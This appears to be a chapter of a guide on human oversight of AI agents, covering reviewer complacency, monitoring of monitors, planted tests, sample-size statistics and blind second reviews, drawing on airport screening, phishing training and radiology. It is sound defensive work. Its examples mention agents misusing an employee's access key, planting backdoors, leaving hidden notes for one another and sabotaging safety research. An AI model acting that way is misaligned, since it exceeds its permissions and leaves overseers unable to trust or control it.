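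The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half, and from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Approval rose for 52 per cent of reviewers, fell for 28 per cent and stayed the same for 20 per cent. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

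Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserve more trust. They may have been overwhelmed by the amount they had to review. Or they may have stopped inspecting the code closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would approve more often but inspect as closely as before.

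This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on the faults a reviewer finds as well as the effort they make. Better code would therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments, and the same reviewers would show both changes.

The study has some evidence that the rise did not happen simply because the agents improved for everyone. The rise followed the number of agent reviews a person had done more closely than the date, and the typical size of the pull requests stayed about the same. Still, a project that works with an agent for months may learn to give it better instructions, so its reviewers would see better code as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

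In January 2025, reviewers in the study approved agents' code 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 37.8 per cent for code written by people in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' code about 10 percentage points more often than people's. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about all code, but either better agents or misplaced trust in agents could explain the change.

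Time data can easily mislead. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This wait includes the hours when nobody had opened the code, so a longer wait doesn't necessarily mean more careful review. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is the more likely cause. Review time is useful only if it is measured from when the reviewer opens the case to when they turn to something else.

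People can also approve fewer individual actions without paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. The Decoder, more cautious about the same data, reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often. If they do interrupt more, they may have moved their attention from routine steps to the moments that need it. But an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and nobody counts the times users should have interrupted and didn't.

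A falling rate of refusals can also be the company's fault. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five approval requests with one who gets hundreds. After three hundred harmless requests, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too. The paper argues that safety is highest when people review some actions rather than all of them. If the approval rate rises with the number of requests, the company should therefore consider sending fewer requests before it blames the reviewer.

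### Is this workplace surveillance?

Tracking a monitor's review times, decisions and eye movements is surveillance, and monitors may reasonably object to it. Psychologists have studied such tracking for decades as electronic performance monitoring. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) pooled 94 samples, totalling 23,461 people, from studies in which employers or experimenters tracked people's work. They found no evidence that tracking improves performance, and found that it is associated with more stress.

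Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, reached a similar result from 70 samples. The correlation between electronic monitoring and performance was −0.01, practically zero. The correlations with stress (0.11) and job satisfaction (−0.10) were small but reliable, and each corresponds to about 1 per cent of the differences between people. Half of these studies date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the fieldwork was in call centres, where the work is far more standardised than judging an agent's transcript. The averages may therefore be a poor guide to reviewers in an AI company.

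The harm seems to depend on what the employer does with the data. Siegel and colleagues found that tracking had a correlation of 0.27 with stress in studies where the system gave people feedback, and −0.02 where it didn't. Job satisfaction also suffered more when employers combined tracking with performance targets. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the workplaces could explain them. They are still a reason not to display every reviewer's approval rate next to a target.

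*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the first meta-analysis, classes the tracking of thoughts, feelings and physiology as more invasive than the tracking of location or task performance. It also finds that people view tracking more favourably when it is less invasive and more open. Tracking gaze and heart rate is thus the most invasive option and gives the least reliable information, so a company that reviews transcripts should not do it.

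Monitors can also game most of the signals that remain. A reviewer who knows that short review times look bad can leave each case open while doing something else. One who worries about a high approval rate can occasionally reject a harmless action, which wastes a colleague's time. A target for the number of requests would probably produce more generic ones, such as "please check this", since participants in the coding experiment stopped at generic checks in 23 of 71 cases even without a target.

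There is slight evidence that tracking itself encourages bad behaviour. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between tracking and counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly or wasting an employer's resources. People may retaliate when they feel distrusted, but it could also be that employers track people more closely where misconduct is already common.

### A reason to rest or to test

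The best answer to both objections is to keep passive signals out of appraisals and use them only to decide when a monitor needs a break or a check. Monitors have little reason to fake a signal if nothing bad happens when it changes. Tracking also tends to hurt job satisfaction more when employers use it for punishment, according to Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*.

When lapses are uncommon, any imperfect signal of them will give many false warnings. As an invented example, suppose a monitor is inattentive on 10 shifts out of 100, and a signal changes on 60 per cent of the inattentive shifts and 10 per cent of the attentive ones. It would change on 6 inattentive shifts and 9 attentive ones, so 9 of the 15 warnings would be about someone who was paying attention. Nine unnecessary breaks would cost a company very little, whereas nine undeserved reprimands would be unfair and would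 teach monitors to hide their lapses.

Overseers should compare a monitor's behaviour with that monitor's own past work on similar cases. Yu and colleagues recommend auditing long runs of approvals by a single reviewer, which makes sense only if "long" depends on the person. An attentive reviewer who normally flags 11.3 per cent of cases has about a 1 in 400 chance of approving 50 in a row. For one who normally flags 2 per cent, the chance is more than a third. A single limit for both would miss changes in the first reviewer and constantly interrupt the second.

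Yu and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend alongside data on defects found later. The defect data are essential because a reviewer who sees only a rising approval rate can stop the rise by rejecting more at random. Letting reviewers choose whether to look would be wise, given the association between feedback and stress.

Another option is to rotate reviewers, which limits how long anyone spends on the same stream of harmless actions. Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend this, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to recognise their own fatigue. But if a reviewer approves more because they have come to understand the agent, rotation wastes that knowledge. Before moving experienced reviewers, a company should find out whether they approve more for that reason or because they have stopped looking.

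A break helps a tired monitor, but not one who has become reluctant to flag problems. If a behavioural signal is still unusual after a break, the company should give the monitor a planted test to measure directly whether they still catch problems. The company should do no more than this on the signal alone, but the test result can justify retraining.

Tracking may cause monitors stress even when it is meant to help them. For *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations. Workers who reported more tracking also reported more stress. The association was no weaker where workers thought the tracking was meant to help them, where their supervisors consulted them, or where they had an influential works council, the elected body that represents employees in German firms. A survey of 29 organisations could have missed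 a modest benefit, and this one didn't test a firm rule against using the data in appraisals. Still, a company can't assume that monitors will find a system supportive because it is described that way.

The company can't keep this data completely separate from appraisals either. A reviewer who keeps failing tests will eventually have to stop reviewing, and an unusual signal may have prompted the first test. The company should explain this to reviewers before it collects anything, and should record only the few signals it will act on, such as active review time and each person's rate of flagging. The team that runs the tests should hold the data and delete it after a few weeks, so that the reviewers' manager can't look it up when deciding on a promotion.

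## How do planted tests show what monitors miss?

A planted test is a case with a known problem that a company secretly puts into a monitor's queue. Because the company knows the right answer, it can count misses that would go unnoticed in ordinary work. If a monitor approves 4 of 20 planted violations, the company can estimate the monitor's miss rate at 20 per cent without waiting for 20 real violations.

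The estimate also helps to interpret a record in which a monitor found nothing. A monitor who catches 80 per cent of problems would miss both of two real problems only 4 per cent of the time, so an empty record from that monitor is good evidence that there were few or no problems to find. This holds only if the planted problems are about as easy to catch as real ones, and most of the method's difficulty is in making them so.

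Very little research has used planted tests on people who oversee AI agents. The nearest published example is Anthropic's study of permission prompts, but its paid testers were users of an agent, not dedicated reviewers. Planted tests for dedicated reviewers have only been proposed. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to seed flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all their agents' activity and report the share that neither automated monitors nor people catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends mixing synthetic failures and replays of near misses into the actions that overseers are asked to approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test a break, a different task or retraining. The evidence on how such tests work in practice comes from airports and office email.

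### Choosing the problems and building the cases

The testing team needs a list of behavior that monitors should catch, such as misusing credentials, reaching the internet from a closed environment or switching off a log. Past incidents are a good source because they show what agents do and what people overlook. For example, OpenAI could give its on-call staff an alert like the one on June 27 and see whether they let the run continue.

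A reviewer's score on planted tests depends heavily on the mix of problems. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 per cent of blatant violations and 40 per cent of subtle ones. If four in five planted violations are blatant, the reviewer will score 84 per cent. If four in five real violations are subtle, the same reviewer will catch only 51 per cent. A company should therefore report a catch rate for each type of problem, and combine the rates only with weights that reflect the risks it faces.

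To build a realistic case, the team can alter a real transcript, as Apollo Research did to test automated reviewers. For example, the team could take the transcript of an ordinary bug fix and add the steps in which the coding agent from earlier used an employee's access key to log in to an unrelated server. Later steps must then reflect what the agent found on the server, the times must be in order, and the alert and summary must come from the software that produces the real ones. Otherwise reviewers may learn to recognize signs of editing instead of the misuse of the key.

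Before using a planted case, someone should confirm that the evidence appears on the reviewer's screen, since nobody can catch a login that isn't in the log. A few experienced reviewers who won't take the test should also try to pick the planted case out of a set of real transcripts. If they succeed much more often than chance, the team needs to rebuild the case.

The team should also build harmless lookalikes, such as an agent that logs in with a key its user gave it for that purpose. Without them, a reviewer who flagged every login would get a perfect score.

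### Inserting a case without causing harm

A company can plant a test before the automated monitor or directly in the human reviewer's queue. Planting it before the monitor tests the whole process, but few of these tests may reach a person. At Anthropic, for example, people read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The filters presumably favour serious cases, but a company will still need to put some tests directly in the queue to measure how well its reviewers perform. Those tests should arrive at irregular times and carry the same labels as real cases, and only the testing team and one or two senior people should know about them.

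The team must also prevent the test from having real effects. A reviewer who catches the planted login may revoke a real employee's key or pause an agent doing useful work, and one who misses a planted backdoor may approve it, after which it may end up in the company's software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a test becomes an incident if it can change a live system when the reviewer fails. It is safest to run the test on a separate agent with worthless credentials and have software block any approved change before it reaches real code.

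Planted tests may lead staff to assume that a real emergency is another test. Monitors should therefore treat every case as real until the testing team tells them otherwise, and the team should do so only after the monitors have responded.

### Scoring, feedback and retirement

The planted violations give a catch rate, and the lookalikes give a false alarm rate. Both rates are based on the same four outcomes that *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out for airport screeners. Together, they show whether a monitor who misses more violations has become worse at telling them from lookalikes or more reluctant to flag.

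A reviewer can flag a planted transcript for the wrong reason. If the agent stole a key and the reviewer objects only that it deleted a temporary file, the reviewer has missed the theft. The team should decide beforehand which explanations count, and the person who scores them shouldn't know who wrote them.

Soon after the reviewer gives a verdict, the team should tell them that the case was a test and show them the passage that mattered. This may be the reviewer's only chance to learn that they overlooked something.

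The team should then retire the case, at least for that reviewer and any colleagues who may have heard about it. Airports can reuse their fictional threats far more often. At one European airport, the average one appeared 376 times in a year, but each time on a different passenger's belongings. A transcript about a stolen key is easier to remember, so the team will need to put the same violation into a new task each time.

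### Fictional bombs on real X-rays

Airports have the longest record with planted tests. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. By 2005, researchers were using the results to assess individual screeners, and many countries now require the system.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use threat image projection for several purposes. It makes threats appear more often, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets. It gives feedback to screeners, most of whom will hardly ever encounter a real bomb. It also measures their performance. Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must take more training and pass an image test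 before they return to work.

Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88 per cent of the fictional threats, and earlier studies elsewhere found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. To check how far these rates can be trusted, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images for realism. After correcting for having deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed, they found that 34 per cent looked unrealistic. In some, the threat lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object. Others were technically sound but showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it.

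Unrealistic threats are probably easier to catch, so the 88 per cent probably overstates how well screeners would do against a real attacker. Even if screeners caught all of the 34 per cent of images rated unrealistic, they would still have caught (88 − 34) / 66, or about 82 per cent, of the rest. That is still high, but the raters may have missed some unrealistic images, because they could report only flaws they consciously noticed and had rarely seen a real bomb to compare with.

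Most of the unrealistic images were ones where the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray. Screeners judged 65 per cent of these unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of images with the threat in a bag. Cluttered bags also made the images more realistic, because they have more places where a bomb could plausibly be. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often, but keeping some threats in trays so that screeners don't stop looking there. For transcripts, the equivalent would be to plant most violations in long, busy runs and a few in short ones.

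Whether projecting threats improves detection is much less certain. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that it should, because screeners see threats more often and get feedback, but they did not compare screeners who had the system with screeners who didn't. The best support is still the laboratory finding that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raise detection. Better evidence shows that the scores can rank screeners, since those who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test.

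American data could have helped to settle the question, but it has large gaps. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined data from the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) tests of its screeners. Airports did not submit complete results in any fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because their software was incompatible with the national database. The TSA also had not analysed the results it did receive for national trends, so for those six years it could not say how its screeners were doing across the country. It later acted on GAO's recommendation to collect complete data.

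### Undercover testers at checkpoints

The TSA also sends testers through checkpoints with guns or simulated bombs. These covert tests check more than image projection does, because the tester goes through the whole checkpoint, including the body scanner and any hand search. A screener who notices a suspicious shape but searches the wrong bag would fail a covert test, even though they would pass an image projection test.

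An organisation that runs planted tests on itself can easily get flattering results. In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) concluded that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably higher than screeners' true performance. It hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Security* (2019) then compared tests run by airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff, covering about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from early 2018. GAO concluded that the TSA office in charge still couldn't ensure the quality of its results. One possible reason is that airport staff were testing their own colleagues, though this is an inference. The detection rates are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the two groups'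 results differed.

An AI company could make the same comparison. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the tests their own department plants but only 65 per cent of similar tests an outside team plants, the department's tests are probably either too easy or being leaked to the reviewers.

GAO also found that one of the TSA's two testing offices used the agency's annual assessment of threats to choose what to test. The other relied largely on professional judgement, which gave little assurance that it was testing the most likely attacks. An AI company's testing team could make the same mistake by planting whichever tests are easiest to write.

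The weaknesses that testers found were not always fixed. From 2015, the testers submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them, which had formally resolved none by September 2018. In some cases it took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the TSA, later added time frames and milestones to the process. Over the same period, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) ran four covert tests of its own and reported "persistent and troubling problems".

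In 2008, GAO urged the TSA to record why screeners failed its tests. The advice also applies to monitoring AI agents, since a reviewer who never read as far as the planted login needs a different remedy from one who saw it but thought it was routine work.

### Does failing a test teach people anything?

Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. This practice, called embedded phishing training, resembles a planted test followed by feedback.

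Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They recorded who clicked on the fake emails, who then did something dangerous such as entering a password, and who reported the emails. The embedded training did not make employees more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that it is unclear which parts of the training, if any, work. It cites the suggestion that simulations and lessons confuse employees, which might explain why some people do better without training. It also says the tests may cause conflict with staff.

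The comparison with reviewers is imperfect because a reviewer's job is to find problems, whereas an office worker opens email to do some other job. Reviewers may therefore take more interest in an explanation of what they missed. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a reviewer who failed a test and read the lesson has improved. It should plant a new case of the same type some weeks later and see whether they catch it.

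Lain and colleagues also found that employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Employees kept reporting over long periods, and handling their reports took an acceptable amount of work. This suggests that an AI company could also benefit from making it easy for ordinary staff to report strange agent behaviour, such as the message board that an OpenAI team saw in late May.

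### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted violations. The catch rate in the sample, p, is 80 per cent, but luck affects which cases the reviewer happened to notice. A standard way to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is the Wilson formula, where n is the number of tests and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

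If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 58 to 92 per cent, so they could be excellent or missing two problems in five. With 64 catches out of 80, the interval narrows to about 70 to 87 per cent. Running four times as many tests roughly halves its width.

Detecting a decline is harder still, because both measurements are uncertain. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 tests in one quarter and 15 of 20 in the next, the measured rate has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent. But even if the reviewer's skill had not changed, the two scores would differ by three or more about three times in ten.

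The number of tests needed in each period is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true catch rates before and after. The constant reflects two choices. If the catch rate really has fallen this far, the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If nothing has changed, it accepts a 5 per cent chance of concluding that something has. For a fall from 90 to 75 per cent, the formula gives 97, and a slightly more careful version gives the numbers below.

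| Catch rate falls from 90% to | Tests needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% | 199 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 60% | 32 |
| 50% | 20 |

These are large numbers for a team that reads 50 transcripts a week. Collecting 100 results will take almost two years if one transcript in 50 is a test, and 20 weeks if one in ten is. A small team can therefore notice a collapse in detection within a month or so, but not a moderate decline.

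Results for individual reviewers are even less reliable, because each reviewer sees only a fraction of the tests. If a company requires reviewers to catch at least 14 of 20 planted tests, someone whose true catch rate is 80 per cent will fail about 9 per cent of the time, and someone whose true rate is 60 per cent will pass about 25 per cent of the time. One poor score therefore justifies retesting a reviewer, but not removing them.

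Near-identical tests also provide less information than the same number of different tests. If the team makes 100 tests by copying 20 cases five times each, a reviewer who recognises one copy will probably recognise the others. If the results for copies of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tests provide only as much information as about 33 independent ones (100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), so the team would learn more from 50 different cases.

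### Problems nobody imagined and tests that everybody recognises

A high score on planted tests shows only that monitors catch the kinds of problem the team thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every stolen key might still ignore agents that leave notes for one another on a server. The team can cover more kinds of problem by basing tests on incidents at other companies and by asking outsiders to write tests without seeing the existing ones. It can't cover every kind, so the company also needs people to reread some of the real cases that monitors have cleared.

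Monitors may also learn to recognise the tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how often monitors catch real problems, because monitors behave differently when they suspect a test. To check for this, a company can occasionally ask monitors, after both real and planted cases, how likely they thought it was that the case was a test. If they are more suspicious of the planted cases, they can at least partly tell them from real ones. The company can then compare the catch rate on tests that monitors suspected with the rate on those they didn't.

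Even perfectly disguised tests change how often reviewers catch problems, because they make problems more common. Suppose one real case in 1,000 is a problem, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.56 treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. According to signal detection theory, this reviewer would catch about 54 per cent of problems at the best threshold. If the company adds tests so that about one case in 50 is a test, the best threshold drops and the catch rate rises to about 90 per cent, but false alarms also rise, from about 7 to about 100 per 1,000 harmless cases. Real people won't adjust this precisely, but the direction agrees with the experiments on rare targets.

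Planted tests help as long as they continue, because the reviewer can't tell which cases are real and so looks for both kinds more readily. If a company tests for only one week each quarter, the reviewer might catch 90 per cent of problems that week and then go back to missing nearly half of them, while the company reports the better number. Running a few tests all the time avoids this, but the company must be able to handle the extra false alarms.

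Tests also take time from real work. If one transcript in ten is planted and the total stays the same, reviewers will read 10 per cent fewer real ones. A reviewer who used to catch 70 per cent of problems would then need to catch about 78 per cent to find as many. Seeing problems more often may well raise the catch rate that much, but the company could avoid cutting the number of real transcripts read by paying for more reviewing hours. During a real surge of alerts, it should stop planting tests and examine afterwards how reviewers coped.

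### From noticing the problem to stopping the agent

Most planted tests end when the monitor flags the case, so they would not catch a failure like the one on June 27, when OpenAI's staff noticed the problem but let the run continue. To catch that kind of failure, a test has to continue until someone with authority decides whether to stop the agent.

A company could run such a test on an agent in an isolated environment. The agent would do something it had no permission to do, and the team would record when the alert arrived, when someone opened it, whom they told and when the agent stopped. The stop command should actually stop the test agent, because a command that people have never used may fail when they need it.

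The book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a similar procedure for testing a gate where a person must approve an agent's action. The tester feeds in the failures the gate should handle and follows each action to its final effect. The tester then checks that the reviewer gets the necessary evidence, that a rejection blocks every route to the action, and that the agent needs new approval if it changes an approved action. The guide's author tried this on a personal approval queue meant to reserve certain decisions for a person, and the queue failed.

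Full exercises take much more effort than planting a transcript, so a company might run only a handful each year. That is too few to measure the success rate precisely. A process that works only 55 per cent of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The exercises are useful mainly when the process fails, because the company can see from the record where the case got stuck. If the reviewer escalated within ten minutes and the message then sat unread for three hours, more training for reviewers won't help.

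The same method can test the decisions of senior staff. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving them deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, on matters the company reserves for people, and counting how many they override. For example, a proposal could be to restart a group of agents after a security repair, when nothing in the file explains why those agents had been attacking the server.

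## How can second reviews find what the first monitor missed?

Planted tests cover only the problems that someone thought to plant, so a company also needs a second reviewer to judge real cases without knowing the first verdict. The best cases to review are those that monitors have cleared. The company should draw them at random, because if a manager picks the ones that look odd, nobody learns anything about the thousands that looked fine.

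### Why checking the flags isn't enough

Investigating a monitor's flags reveals false alarms, but the misses are all among the cleared cases.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check on its work failed none of 100 test conversations, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. Statisticians have a formula that corrects a monitor's flags for its known errors. If A is the share of cases flagged, H the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, the base rate is

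b = (A − F) / (H − F).

If a monitor flags 10 per cent of cases, catches 20 per cent of problems and never raises a false alarm, half of all cases must contain a problem. But if it flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, however many cases contain a problem. A company that has looked only at flagged cases also doesn't know H, the share of problems the monitor catches.

A small sample of both flagged and unflagged cases can show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of labels that an AI model had assigned to LinkedIn data. In 350 records, readers who didn't see the labels found 62 misses and 8 false alarms, so the paper recommends drawing the next sample from the unflagged records.

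### What can a sample without misses rule out?

Suppose monitors have cleared 50,000 cases, and a second reviewer rereads 300 of them at random and finds no missed problems. If 1 per cent of the cleared cases contained a missed problem, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So the company can be 95 per cent confident that the monitors missed problems in no more than about 1 per cent of the cases they cleared, but that could still be 500 cases.

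The second reviewer will overlook some problems too. If they catch only 80 per cent, the limit rises to 1.25 per cent, or 625 cases. In general, after n rereads without a miss by a reviewer with catch rate s, the upper limit is approximately

3 / (n × s).

The table assumes that the second reviewer catches 80 per cent of problems and that the monitors caught 100 problems over the same period.

| Cleared cases reread, no misses found | Misses there could still be among 50,000 | Lowest catch rate this allows |
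|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,875 | 5% |
| 300 | 625 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 188 | 35% |
| 6,000 | 31 | 76% |

Even if reviewers reread 300 transcripts and find no missed problems, the monitors might have caught only one problem in seven. Rereading 6,000 would give a much firmer answer, but at half an hour per transcript it would take 3,000 hours. When problems are rare, measuring the catch rate with planted tests takes less work, and random rereading is mainly useful for discovering problems that nobody thought to plant.

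If the sample contains misses, the company can use them to estimate how many the first monitor missed in total. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of academic papers that evaluate language models, checked its own coverage this way. In a random sample of 9,379 records that its search had left out, 336 belonged in the survey, which implies that the search missed about 4,761 papers in all. It had found 7,138, so it caught about 60 per cent of the papers that belonged.

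An AI classifier made those second judgements, and its false alarms would inflate the estimate. If it wrongly included 1 per cent of the papers that didn't belong, about 90 of the 336 would be errors. Someone should therefore investigate each apparent miss before the company counts it.

### Choosing the cases and hiding the verdict

A company can learn more from the same number of rereads if it samples risky cases more heavily, as long as it weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 cleared cases involve passwords or access keys. The second reviewer rereads 150 of those and 150 of the other 48,000, and finds three misses, all in the risky group. That is 2 per cent of the risky cases reread, so the best estimate is 40 misses across all 50,000 cases. Treating all 300 rereads as one simple random sample would give a miss rate of 1 per cent and an estimate of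 500.

The choice of cases for a second review also affects which errors it finds. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a human check of 90 cybersecurity tasks, drawn from 1,400 on which two rounds of AI review had agreed. Two people independently reread each of the 90 without seeing the AI's labels, and the check changed only two labels, both false alarms. But the sample deliberately included extra tasks in which the AI had reported a fault, so it was better suited to finding false alarms than misses.

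A second reviewer who receives only cleared cases knows the first verdict. To hide it, the company should mix in flagged cases and a few planted tests, which also measure the second reviewer's own catch rate. Without these additions, real problems would be even rarer among the second reviewer's cases than among the first's. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 alerts, 2 per cent of all alerts were real problems, but only 5 of the 887 cleared alerts (about 0.6 per cent) were.

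Breast screening in England provides a large comparison between reviewers who could see the first verdict and reviewers who couldn't. Two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1.12 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. But when the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3 per cent of the time either way.

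Hiding the first reader's verdict made second readers more independent about flagged cases but made no difference to cleared ones. This may be because first readers clear about 95 per cent of women, so second readers expect that verdict. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83 per cent of cancers when verdicts were hidden and 76 per cent when they were visible. Neither study proves that hiding verdicts would help reviewers of AI agents find missed problems, but it takes little effort and prevents reviewers from simply deferring to a colleague.

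### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

When two people independently read the same cases, the overlap in what they find gives an estimate of how much they both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 problems, another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 60 per cent. If 30 problems are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 50:

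estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together, they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different problems, so about four remain.

This works only if the second reviewer is equally likely to find a problem whether or not the first has found it. If there were another 30 problems of a kind that neither reviewer recognises, their findings and the overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 80. The reviewers would seem to have found 92 per cent of the problems when they had found 58 per cent.

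The estimate can also be too low when each reviewer is capable of finding every problem. Suppose each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each of 40 blatant problems and a 20 per cent chance of catching each of 60 subtle ones. Each would find about 48 problems, and both would find about 35 of the same ones, giving an estimate of 66 instead of 100. Companies should therefore treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

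Reviewers can miss many of the same problems. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) pooled human audits of records with 33 known problems. The score for identifying the problems rose from 21.9 per cent with one audit to 33.9 per cent with two and 47.0 per cent with all the audits of each record (three to six). Even then, 16 of the problems were not even partially identified in any audit.

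Reviewers can also share a blind spot because of their instructions. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, did not look for two kinds of error. It reported both as not measured, following its rule that a class of error nobody hunted for "is not measured, and is never zero". Likewise, a company that asks second reviewers to look only for misused credentials should not report that it found no other problems.

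### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two reviewers who clear every case without reading it will always agree and catch nothing. When problems are rare, even careful reviewers agree mostly because they both clear the harmless cases.

Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for defects. The two reviewers agreed on 72 of them, or 90 per cent. But one flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, and they both flagged only 8 of the 16 that either had flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had caught a genuine defect that the other had missed.

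Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa in this example is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It is fairer than the raw 90 per cent because it corrects for agreement expected by chance, but it still measures only agreement. Two reviewers who both believe that any login with a valid key is harmless could reach a kappa of 1 while missing every stolen key. Checking whether reviewers are right requires cases with known answers or a proper investigation of the evidence.

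### What radiology has learned from second readings

Radiologists have been rereading each other's images since the 1940s. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies outside routine screening, in which the two readings differed in 0.4 to 22 per cent of cases. The 0.4 per cent figure is for emergency head scans and counts only clinically significant errors. The 22 per cent figure is for images reread by specialists at a children's hospital, who were more accurate than the first readers 90 per cent of the time when a final diagnosis was available. Two quality programmes that each covered about 11,000 examinations found disagreement in 2.7 and 4.4 per cent of them.

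An extra reader usually finds more, but not as much more as if readers' misses were unrelated. In one study of lung scans, a single reader found 64 per cent of nodules, two found 79 per cent and three found 87 per cent. If their misses had been unrelated, two readers would have found 87 per cent and three about 95 per cent. The nodules came from only nine patients, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but we would expect such a gap if some nodules are hard for everyone to find.

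Two reviewers can also catch more by working separately. In a study of 100 chest X-rays, single readers caught 33 per cent of lung cancers, with a false alarm rate of 8 per cent. Pairs who read separately caught 46 per cent when a flag from either reader counted, with a false alarm rate of 13 per cent. Pairs who discussed the images until they agreed caught 37 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 8 per cent. Second reviewers of AI agents should therefore record their own verdicts before discussing a case.

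Routine peer review has been less successful. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's programme, a second doctor rereads a share of past examinations and scores the first reading from 1 (agree) to 4 (a finding that a radiologist should almost always make). Goldberg-Stein explains that a score of 3 was ambiguous because it didn't distinguish a real error from a reasonable difference of opinion. The reviewers can see the first reading, and according to *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, they typically report discrepancies in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

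Some studies that hide the first radiologist's reading from the second have found disagreement in 30 per cent of cases or more, a higher rate than in routine peer review. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* mentions that some people blame the difference on radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. However, the studies also include more abnormal images, and most disagreements are about missed abnormalities, so the studies would find more disagreement even if every reviewer were frank.

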